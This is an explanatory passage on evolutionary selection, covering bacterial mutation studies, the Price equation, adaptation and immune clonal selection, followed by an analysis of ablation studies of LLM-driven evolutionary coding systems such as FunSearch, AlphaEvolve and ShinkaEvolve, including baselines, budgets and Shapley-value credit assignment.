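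The lactose experiments took longer to explain, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (Frenoy and Bonhoeffer, 2018) describes two candidates. Starvation may raise the mutation rate across the whole genome. Alternatively, some cells may carry extra copies of the defective gene, which still works slightly. These cells would grow slowly, and each extra copy would be another place where a repair could occur. *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* presents evidence that the repairs don't arise through extra copies. On either account, a mutation's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to occur. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes that many useless mutations also arise in the lactose system, as one would expect if the mutations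 aren't directed.

Herrmann, Koprowska and colleagues (2022), in *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi*, tested another bacterium, which could grow on benzoate only by making many extra copies of a group of genes. Colonies appeared over several weeks, as if the plates were inducing the mutations. The researchers used a fluctuation test with 122 cultures and *replica plating*, which means pressing copies of one plate of colonies onto several others and checking whether mutant colonies appear at the same places. They found that the mutants descended from cells that already had a few extra copies before selection started, and that the remaining steps happened on the plates.

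Frenoy and Bonhoeffer found a related problem with estimates of mutation rates under stress. The standard method infers the number of cell divisions from the final population size, which assumes that no cells die. If many die, the population needs more divisions to reach the same size, and each division is another chance to mutate. After they corrected for this, the apparent increase in mutation rate from the antibiotic kanamycin disappeared, and the increase from norfloxacin fell from 14-fold to 6-fold. Leaving out these extra divisions is like leaving out failed runs when evaluating an AI system.

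Even if mutation is not directed, some mutations arise much more often than others. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, argues that long-term evolution depends on which variants mutation introduces as well as on which ones selection favors. Melamed, Nov and colleagues (2022), in *De novo mutation rates at the single-mutation resolution*, measured how often individual mutations arise in part of a human hemoglobin gene, using sperm from seven donors from Ghana and four from Europe. They found that the sickle-cell mutation, which protects carriers against malaria, arises at different rates in the two groups. This could be a bias toward a useful mutation, but a sample of eleven men can't show that malaria caused it.

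### The Price equation

The fluctuation test can show when variation arose, but it doesn't divide an improvement into shares. George Price, a former chemist who taught himself population genetics, published an equation in 1970 that does. Suppose each parent has a trait value z and leaves w offspring, and Δz is the difference between the average value of its offspring and its own. Then the change in the population's average trait value is

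Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

A bar or an E means an average over the parents. The *covariance*, Cov(w, z), measures how far parents with high trait values tend to have more offspring, and the term containing it is the contribution of selection among parents. The other term, which biologists call the transmission term, is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the number of offspring.

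The equation follows from averaging z over all offspring. An offspring's value is on average its parent's value plus Δz, so the offspring average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, which equals E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. By the definition of covariance, E(wz) equals Cov(w, z) + w̄z̄. Substituting this and subtracting the parents' average, z̄, gives the equation.

Suppose four programs score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an archive uses them to seed 0, 0, 1 and 3 new programs:

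| Parent's score (z) | Offspring (w) | Average gain per child (Δz) | w × z | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 24 | 1.5 |
| **Average: 5** | **1** | | **7.5** | **0.625** |

The covariance is 7.5 − (1 × 5) = 2.5 and the transmission term is 0.625, so the average score rises by 3.125, from 5 to 8.125. Exact copies of the parents would have raised it to 7.5, so the choice of parents accounts for 80% of the gain and the changes made to them for 20%.

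A positive transmission term suggests that whatever makes the changes does better than random editing, because random edits to a working program usually make it worse. But the Price equation is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't identify the cause of the covariance. An archive that assigned offspring at random would sometimes produce the same covariance of 2.5.

The transmission term can also include selection that an observer doesn't see. Suppose the program scoring 6 produced four drafts of its child, which scored 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the system used only the best one. The drafts averaged 5.5, so the changes lowered the score by half a point on average, and choosing the best draft added 1.5. Someone who saw only the surviving child would credit the whole gain of 1 to the process that wrote it. Applying the equation again to the four drafts separates the two effects,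 if somebody kept the rejected drafts.

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who build search programs modeled on natural selection, have used Price's equation for decades. Lee Altenberg's *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995) used it to argue that such a program's success depends on how parents' scores relate to the scores their offspring can reach. Selecting good parents helps little if altering them produces offspring no better than random ones. In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation* (2004), Jeffrey Bassett, Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong gave separate terms to mutation and to crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and tracked how widely each operation's effects varied. An operation that lowers scores on average can still be the main source of new best scores if its results vary enough, because the next round of selection discards the failures.

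### Adaptation executers

Selection leaves behind individuals with certain traits, but those individuals aren't necessarily trying to achieve what selection favored. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) made this argument in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describing organisms as "adaptation executers" rather than fitness maximizers, where *fitness* means, roughly, success in leaving descendants. An organism runs mechanisms that tended to raise its ancestors' fitness in their environment. It needn't represent fitness or adjust its behavior when those mechanisms stop raising it.

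Sea turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is usually the sea, and hatchlings that went that way survived. On a beach with street lamps they often crawl inland and die. Similarly, people's taste for sugar once led them to ripe fruit and now leads them to soft drinks. In each case, one can distinguish a mechanism from a pursuit of fitness by changing the surroundings so that the two would produce different behavior.

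The argument is compatible with organisms pursuing goals. A hungry wolf changes direction when its prey does, and people make plans that serve goals no ancestor had. What evolution favored is therefore weak evidence of an individual's goals, and the individual's behavior in unfamiliar situations is better evidence. Many writers use this point when they compare training neural networks to evolution.

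### Whether to treat organisms as if they maximize fitness

Biologists who study animal behavior can make good predictions by treating animals as if they were maximizing something. Geoffrey Parker worked out how long a male dung fly should stay with a female. Staying longer lets him fertilize more of her eggs, with diminishing returns, but leaves him less time to find another female. The calculation gave about 41 minutes, and the flies stayed for about 36. The fly does not do this calculation, but assuming that its behavior is close to the best available predicts roughly how long it stays.

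Alan Grafen has tried to show when this assumption is justified. In *The Formal Darwinism Project in Outline* (2014), he used the Price equation to connect changes in gene frequencies with the mathematics of a decision-maker who chooses the best available option. Every individual behaves optimally if and only if selection changes nothing and no possible variant could spread. Andy Gardner (2009), in *Adaptation as Organism Design*, defended the related view that natural selection explains why organisms appear designed to maximize their *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, weighted by how closely related they are.

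In *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2016), Jonathan Birch replied that Grafen's results do not establish a maximization principle of real biological significance. He thinks biologists should stop looking for a universal principle and identify conditions under which selection does maximize fitness, then show that those conditions held for a particular trait.

Selection can reach a stable point at which most individuals are not optimal, as with the sickle-cell gene. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a severe disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with no copies have 90% of the fitness of those with one, and people with two copies have 20%. Selection then holds the gene at a frequency of one in nine. At that frequency, only about 20% of people have one copy, the fittest combination, while 79% have none and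 1% have two. Further selection can't improve this, because parents who each have one copy can have children with any of the three combinations.

Samir Okasha (2018), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, distinguishes between treating an organism as an agent with goals and treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. He is doubtful about treating selection as an agent, partly because it doesn't reliably increase average fitness. He accepts talk of an organism's goals when it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. This condition can fail even inside a single animal. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype, which spreads at their expense. It disables the sperm that lack it and so reaches 90% or more of their offspring, although males with two copies are sterile or die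 before birth.

Samuel Levin and Grafen (2019) answered some of these objections in *Inclusive Fitness Is an Indispensable Approximation for Understanding Organismal Design*. They argue that maximization need not hold exactly to explain why organisms look designed, and that no rival idea explains it as well. The dispute therefore seems to be largely about what can be concluded from an approximation. The dung fly calculation predicts well enough how long flies mate, but it would be a poor reason to expect a fly moved to a laboratory to find a new way to increase its fitness.

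Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticized an earlier step in the reasoning, the assumption that a trait is an adaptation at all. Their example was the tapering triangular spaces below the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which are filled with well-fitted mosaics. The spaces exist because a dome on rounded arches leaves gaps, and the artists made use of them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided organisms into traits, invented an adaptive story for each one, and replaced any story that failed with another. A trait might instead be a by-product of another trait, a result of how the body develops, or a product of chance.

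George Williams, a strong believer in natural selection, had already asked for similar restraint. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), he called adaptation an "onerous concept" that biologists should use only where they need it. A fox that repeatedly walks through deep snow to a henhouse packs down a path and saves itself effort, but that is no reason to conclude that its paws evolved for packing snow. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), Ernst Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin that researchers should still try adaptive explanations first, because nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance. That is sensible advice about the order for testing explanations, but testing an explanation first doesn't make it more likely to be true.

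### A selection loop inside one organism

The immune system contains a complete selection loop inside one body. A person can make antibodies (proteins that bind to invaders) against chemicals that none of their ancestors encountered. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the invader acts as a mold, and that the antibody protein folds around it into a matching shape. His proposal explains antibodies by adaptive response, much like the idea that a virus makes bacteria resistant.

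Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed the alternative, *clonal selection*, in 1957. In the 1920s he had found some of the best early evidence that bacteria become resistant before they meet a virus. According to his theory, the body already contains an enormous variety of immune cells, each making its own kind of antibody. An invader binds to the few cells whose antibodies happen to fit, and those cells multiply. Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg tested a prediction of the theory in 1958 by immunizing rats against two strains of bacteria and examining single cells. None of the cells they tested made antibodies against both strains.

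Later research showed how the loop works. As an antibody-producing cell develops, it cuts and rejoins segments of its DNA largely at random, which produces the initial variety of antibodies. After an infection begins, the cells that bind the invader multiply, and enzymes mutate their antibody genes at about a million times the normal rate. The mutated cells then compete for the invader's molecules and for survival signals from other immune cells. Those that bind more strongly tend to survive and go through further rounds of mutation and competition. Herman Eisen and Gregory Siskind showed in 1964 that the antibodies in immunized rabbits bound more tightly as the weeks passed.

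Enzymes concentrate the mutations in the antibody genes when the cells are responding to an infection. But the mutations are not biased toward changes that improve the antibody's fit, and many make it worse.

Whether a rabbit's immune response counts as selection or as adaptive response depends on whether the unit is the cell or the whole animal. The rabbit responds adaptively to an infection, improving its antibodies within weeks and retaining the result. Its immune cells undergo selection, because they vary and most of their lineages die out. Evolution built this process by selecting among whole animals over hundreds of millions of years, so one selection loop produced another. The improved antibody genes stay in the rabbit's immune cells and do not pass into its eggs or sperm, so its offspring inherit only the machinery for searching, and each has to search again.

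## Swapping the parts of evolutionary coding agents

An outer loop is easier to take apart than an immune system. In an *ablation*, engineers replace the archive with random sampling, put in a different model or rewrite the scoring function, and then run the system again. The Price equation can divide one run's improvement between the choice of parents and the changes made to them, but engineers have to replace a part to find out whether something simpler would have done as well.

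### How FunSearch works

To use FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, a person writes a function that scores solutions and a program skeleton with one part left for the system to improve. For the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of grid points with no three in a line, the skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The search changes only the priority function, which at first gives every point the same priority.

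A database keeps the programs in separate populations, or *islands*. In each round it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code. The prompt presents them as successive versions, and the model writes the next one. An evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise the program joins its parents' island, where later rounds can use it as a parent.

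Within an island, programs that get the same score on every test input form a cluster. The chance of choosing cluster i is

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all clusters j),

where s is a cluster's score and T is a setting called the temperature. A cluster that scores T points higher than another is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to supply a parent. T falls as the island fills up, which makes selection stricter, and then returns to its starting value. Every four hours the system deletes all the programs in the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a surviving one. A population that is stuck therefore doesn't use up the budget for long.

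In FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google code model, without training it on their problems. They think the model uses little context about the problem and mainly supplies varied programs, with an occasional interesting idea. They also found that the choice of model made little difference, as long as it had been trained on enough code. Both points suggest that much of the optimization took place in the search and selection loop around the model.

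People contributed as well. FunSearch raised the best known lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The capacity describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric constructions, which made the space much smaller, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain came after people narrowed the search.

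### What AlphaEvolve adds

AlphaEvolve keeps this loop and enlarges most of its parts. It can change whole codebases instead of a single function. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it uses two models, the fast Gemini Flash to explore many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro to supply fewer but deeper suggestions.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve takes instructions from a pool of prompts and takes earlier code from its database. Only the top-ranked correct programs enter the database. Besides islands, the database can use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best one of each type, so an unusual program can survive even if a more ordinary one scores higher.

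Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the evaluator as the system's fitness function and say the user typically provides it. Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

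### Replacing the loop with plain sampling

Outsiders can't run ablations on AlphaEvolve because Google DeepMind hasn't released its code. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) instead tests ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method gets a budget of $20 per problem, models from the Gemini 2.5 family, and a prompt with very little mathematical advice.

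ShinkaEvolve was compared with two simple alternatives. The first, best-of-n, drew up to 2,000 programs independently from the same prompt and kept the best. The second worked in rounds of 20 programs and started again from scratch after ten rounds. From the second round on, the prompt included three programs from the previous round with their scores, chosen at random from those that had run successfully. This method gives the model feedback without selecting parents by score.

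| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
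| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Max–min distance ratio | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, with two exact ties in each case. On these problems, choosing parents by score seems to have added little beyond what the model could do when given a few earlier attempts.

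The comparison is not very precise, because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. An earlier workshop version by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. In the later paper, it did so on four. The researchers had adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings for the later paper because it was not competitive with its defaults, which may explain part of the change.

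The kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, is the clearest exception. All three $20 methods ended far below both AlphaEvolve's 593 and the previous best of 592, found by mathematicians. Models tend to build an arrangement from scratch in their first answer instead of extending a known one, so many successive improvements probably help on this problem. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was likely much larger.

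Feedback mattered more in Kaggle machine learning competitions. With 24 hours per competition, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of ten, while independent sampling did so on only three. First attempts almost always produced errors, so both methods needed a step in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code.

### Changing the problem

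Every method reached 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality. Gideoni and colleagues used this problem to test whether the search or the formulation was limiting the result. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each is never negative beyond some distance from zero, and the product of the two distances can't fall below a constant C. Nobody knows C exactly, but every suitable function gives an upper bound on it.

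AlphaEvolve's formulation, which came from earlier work by mathematicians, built the function from four polynomial terms, leaving three numbers to adjust. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and allowed eight terms. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. AlphaEvolve had improved the previous bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039.

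The old limit probably came from the small set of functions the formulation allowed, since a search can't select a candidate it can't express. This was only one problem, but Gideoni and colleagues point out that Georgiev and colleagues noticed something similar across 67 problems. There, a better formulation, or telling the system about a theorem, could determine whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

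The prompt can have a smaller effect of the same kind. When the model had a function that finds the largest possible circles for given centers, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's circle packing result with 1,000 programs. Guidance could also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs that started from a trivial program, but two of the three runs that started from a more elaborate program, which arranged the circles in rings, ended with worse packings.

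### Selecting for luck

The same researchers also tested systems that design scaffolds. ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another evolutionary system, wrote programs that called a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Each system picked the scaffold that did best on the 2024 questions, and the researchers tested it on the 2025 questions. They compared these scaffolds with a *majority vote*, a fixed rule that runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

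The majority vote did best on the new questions. Its accuracy fell by about 5% from one year to the next, perhaps because the later questions were harder, while the accuracy of every scaffold found by search fell by more than 10%.

The systems had judged each scaffold on 30 questions, asking each question three times. Based on the figures Gideoni and colleagues give for the majority vote, accuracy measured this way has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 5 points above its true accuracy, roughly the size of the extra drop. Retesting the scaffolds ten times per question confirmed that their accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the search had recorded.

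Retesting the promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing one removed most of the problem. With this extra check, independent sampling found a better scaffold, but that scaffold only equaled a majority vote of ten.

A verifier that is exact on the cases it checks can also mislead. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied runs on ten programming contest problems where the search could see a public score but private tests decided the ranking. They scored the winning programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests and found that 9 had improved on both scores, 9 had improved on the public score but worsened on the private one, and 12 had not changed on the private one.

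On one contest problem, OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests. ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 on the same tests, although its public score rose. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the choice of problem predicted this overfitting to the public score better than the choice of system did.

### What the rounds contribute

A final score gives little information about what happened during the search, so Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 complete runs of 100 rounds each. The runs covered four open-source systems, five models and 16 tasks, and produced 10,672 different programs. A language model sorted the edits into nine types:

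- changing numerical settings
- refining an existing routine
- replacing a core algorithm
- adding a component
- making the code faster
- fixing a bug
- removing a component
- reorganizing the code
- adding or removing an outside library

On a sample of 200 edits, the model and a human judge gave exactly the same labels 74.5% of the time.

Changing numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits involving an outside library and about 1.6 times as high for edits that made the code faster or replaced a core algorithm. The library figure is based on only 104 edits, and library edits were the only type on which the language model and the human judge agreed poorly.

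The model also often restored deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines it added were identical to lines already deleted in the same lineage, usually about five rounds earlier. In one run, a setting went from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then went through the same change again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The archive keeps good programs, but apparently it doesn't give the model a useful record of what has already failed.

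The median winning program was only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Any search with selection rejects most of its proposals, but with so few edits kept, a 100-round run depends heavily on a handful of good ones.

To test whether those good edits were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had set a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible. That seems too generous, because the prompt already contained the parent program, which may have scored nearly as well. In one case, replays that went back to the parent still got 96%. A median of 76% fits at least as well with the idea that each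 new best was a lucky draw that the loop kept.

They also replaced the later rounds with an ordinary numerical optimizer. A single model call picked out up to eight numbers in a program from the middle of a run, and Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to choose the next values, tested 24 settings. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The tuned program matched or beat the best program of the full run in 13 of the 15 cases where the researchers could compare them. On one task, the full run reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

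So on these mathematical tasks, much of the loop's work late in a run was numerical tuning that doesn't need a language model. The experiment doesn't show that the early rounds are replaceable, since the optimizer needed a program from the run as its starting point.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of rounds by holding the number of model calls fixed and varying only how they are divided into rounds. With 128 calls, for example, a loop can run one round of 128 proposals, 128 rounds of one proposal, or anything in between. Each round starts from the best program so far. A single round is best-of-n, so comparing it with multiple rounds shows how much building on earlier results adds.

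The researchers tested five small open models on three geometry problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with ten runs per setting. A score of 1 meant matching the best published result. With 128 calls and an eight-billion-parameter model, the best way of dividing the calls into rounds beat best-of-n by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on the max–min distance problem. A larger model still gained 0.115 on the distance problem with 512 calls, but the gain fell to 0.016 for the smaller model, whose scores had leveled off. These figures slightly overstate the loop's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several divisions after seeing the results.

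The best division between rounds and proposals per round depended on the problem. Many divisions worked about equally well on circle packing, while the distance problem needed a balance of the two. Xing and colleagues suggest that each problem has one good family of algorithms. When the model rarely proposes that family, a round with many proposals is more likely to include it, and later rounds can then improve that proposal.

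Larger models did better per call but used more computation per call. When the researchers counted arithmetic operations instead of calls, most of the difference disappeared among the models that could do the task. On the distance problem, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters fell on almost the same curve. A small model with more selection could therefore replace a larger model making fewer proposals.

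Runs with identical settings gave very different results because some got stuck early. Xing and colleagues therefore kept ten runs going and used a *bandit algorithm*, a rule for dividing trials among options of unknown value, to decide which run received the next call. With the model, prompt and evaluator unchanged, they report an average score 12.3% higher than that of the strongest island-based baseline.

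The published averages give the bandit a 12.3% advantage when the best of three bandit rules for each of eight combinations of model and problem is compared with the best of three island systems. About 80% of the difference comes from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage falls to about 8% if the simple loop that always builds on the best program is included as a baseline. The hardest problem has the largest gains but also the largest errors. With the 8B Qwen model, the bandit averaged 0.87 with a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.74 for ShinkaEvolve. Better allocation probably helps when runs often fail, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

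An earlier study, *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger advantage for working in rounds. Models wrote rules for four problems, such as packing items into bins or planning a route through many cities. The simplest loop showed the model the best rule so far, asked for another and kept the new one only if it scored higher. With 500 calls to GPT-3.5, this loop gave better average results than 100,000 independent samples from the same model.

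Sampling from a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a search loop. After 10,000 independent samples each, the best rules from eight models, including a small CodeLlama, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were 4.2% to 4.6% worse than the best known results. The small CodeLlama in the same simple loop did better than all of them. More elaborate loops had no consistent advantage over the simple one, and the ranking of the loops changed with the problem and the model.

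### Replacing the model

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite experiment, keeping the loop fixed and changing the model. It tested 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, writing prompts, finding equations and designing packing rules. Every model started from the same initial population and made 300 proposals per run, with two runs per task. Final average scores ranged from 59.3 for GPT-3.5 to 81.6 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

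That Mistral model ranked only seventh on the best of 12 direct attempts. GPT-4o ranked first on that measure and scored 77.4 in the loop. Models with almost the same direct scores often got very different scores in the loop.

The strongest predictor of the final score was how often a model's proposal beat the programs it had been shown. How much the proposals differed from earlier ones barely predicted the score. Since a run that improves often will tend to end with a high score anyway, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the link with an experiment. They paired models with similar direct performance and let the one that improved programs less often write a growing share of the proposals. Results got much worse on route planning and packing, and less clearly worse on writing prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the paired models may also have differed in other ways.

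A model's contribution to a loop therefore depends partly on a skill separate from answering well on the first attempt. Two systems with the same loop can get very different amounts of useful work from their models, and counting samples would not show the difference.

### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to conflict at first. In one study, $20 of independent sampling kept up with an elaborate loop. In another, independent sampling lost to a simple loop even with 200 times as many samples.

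Much of the difference comes from how far a single proposal can get. In the $20 experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote complete optimization programs that could each run for up to five minutes. These programs did their own numerical search, so one good program could nearly reach the best known result without further rounds. In the 2024 study, a weaker model wrote a short rule that the evaluator applied as written, so the rule could improve only if a person or a loop revised it.

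*Saturation* also hides differences between methods. ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 12.88923 on the max–min distance ratio, so that problem can't show which of them is better. The tie may mean that the problem is easy, that the result is the best possible, or that the formulation doesn't allow anything better. Xing and colleagues' gain of 0.016 came from a similar situation and doesn't contradict their gains of about 0.1 elsewhere.

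With more model calls, a loop can build on many small improvements, which may be why AlphaEvolve did so well on the kissing number. More calls can also make up for a weaker model. FunSearch used around a million samples, and its results hardly depended on which code model it used. In the later comparison of 15 models, each run had only 300 proposals, and the choice of model mattered a great deal.

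The model also has to be good enough to produce valid solutions for selection to choose from. On the hardest of Xing and colleagues' problems, two island systems with Llama 3.1 8B produced no valid solution in 512 calls and scored zero. A very strong model, on the other hand, may reach the best known result immediately. Loops seem to add the most between these extremes, when a model rarely solves the whole problem at once but can often improve a partial solution.

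Most of the models in these experiments are now well behind the best available. As models improve, a direct answer should be nearly as good as a long search on more problems. In a recent example, GPT-6 Astra came within one step of LinCodeEvolve's distance on one coding theory target. Loops would still be useful, since people could apply them to harder problems.

Claims that one system is better than another depend on the same conditions. In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found that their open-source system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. When Xing and colleagues ran CodeEvolve with smaller models, it scored below ShinkaEvolve in seven of eight comparisons. Both results can be correct, but neither shows that one archive is better in general.

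### A minimal protocol

Anyone who wants to know how much a loop contributed to a result needs at least the following:

1. Give every method the same prompt, starting program and scoring function. Xing and colleagues suspect that much of ShinkaEvolve's strong result on circle packing came from a prompt that named a suitable numerical library.
2. Give every method the same budget, measured in whatever is scarce: money, evaluations or time. Runs used to adjust a method's settings count towards its budget.
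3. Run each method several times with different random seeds, and report all the results. Ten runs, as in Xing and colleagues' experiments, would be a reasonable start. A useful summary is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, with ties counting half.
4. Include the same two baselines as Gideoni and colleagues: independent samples, and rounds that pass on earlier programs at random.
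5. Repeat both the loop and the baselines with a different model.
6. Repeat them with a different formulation of the problem. If all the methods stop at the same score and then all improve together, the formulation was probably the limit.
7. Test the winners on cases that the search never used, unless the verifier checks the complete solution exactly.

Testing every combination of three methods, two models and two formulations is expensive. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations, at $20 per run, would cost $2,400 per problem. Independent sampling can be cheaper, because one pool of a few thousand samples can replace many small runs. Random subsets of the pool show how often a smaller run would have found a program as good as the loop's.

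The model swap and the sampling baseline need to be combined because a strong model and a search loop can each compensate for the lack of the other. Suppose a system with both performs equally well when the loop is removed or when the strong model is replaced with a weak one. Someone who made only one change at a time would conclude that neither part mattered. The weak model without the loop might still fail completely, and only an experiment that makes both changes would show it.

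## Assigning credit for a discovery

Single ablations can also give too much credit when a result needs two parts at once. Suppose a model proposes programs and a verifier picks out the ones that work. Without the model there are no programs to check, and without the verifier nobody can find the one good program among thousands of bad ones. Removing either part loses the whole result, so treating each loss as a share of the credit would give 100% to the model and another 100% to the verifier.

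An ablation measures what one part adds when all the others are in place. These amounts sum to the whole result only if each part adds the same amount regardless of which others are present, which is rarely true in a search system.

### Averaging over every order

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the parts that produced it. His method starts with none of the parts, adds them one at a time, and measures how much each addition improves the result. It does this for every possible order. A part's *Shapley value* is the average improvement from adding it, taken over all the orders, and the values of all the parts add up to the total improvement.

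In an invented example, a team wants to beat the record on a geometry problem. It has a strong model in place of a weak one, a search loop in place of a single output, and a new formulation of the problem that a mathematician worked out. The team runs all eight combinations many times:

| Strong model | Search loop | New formulation | Runs that beat the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0% |
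| yes | no | no | 6% |
| no | yes | no | 0% |
| no | no | yes | 0% |
| yes | yes | no | 30% |
| yes | no | yes | 36% |
| no | yes | yes | 12% |
| yes | yes | yes | 90% |

Removing one part from the complete system costs 78 points for the model, 60 for the formulation and 54 for the loop. That makes 192 points, more than twice the 90 there are to share. The six orders give these gains:

| Order of adding the parts | Gain from model | Gain from loop | Gain from formulation |
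|---|---|---|---|
| Model, loop, formulation | 6 | 24 | 60 |
| Model, formulation, loop | 6 | 54 | 30 |
| Loop, model, formulation | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Loop, formulation, model | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Formulation, model, loop | 36 | 54 | 0 |
| Formulation, loop, model | 78 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **39** | **24** | **27** |

The model gets 39 of the 90 points, but that number depends heavily on what replaces a part when it is removed. Last year's model beats the record in 3% of runs on its own, 18% with the loop, 24% with the formulation and 66% with both. If the team compares the strong model with last year's model instead of a very weak one, the strong model's value falls to 13 points, the loop's rises to 34 and the formulation's rises to 40, even though the complete system is unchanged.

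Each part's credit also depends on how people divide the system. If a result needs three parts, including the model and the loop around it, each gets a third of the credit. If someone then counts the loop as two necessary parts, an archive and a verifier, the model's share drops to a quarter.

Shapley values also don't show how the parts interact. The model and the verifier each get half the credit if the result needs both, but also if either could produce the full result alone. The success rates for all the combinations distinguish these cases, so they are more useful to publish than the values calculated from them. A high value is also no evidence that a part compares alternatives or represents the target, since a random number generator would get a large share if the search failed without it.

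### Records built on earlier records

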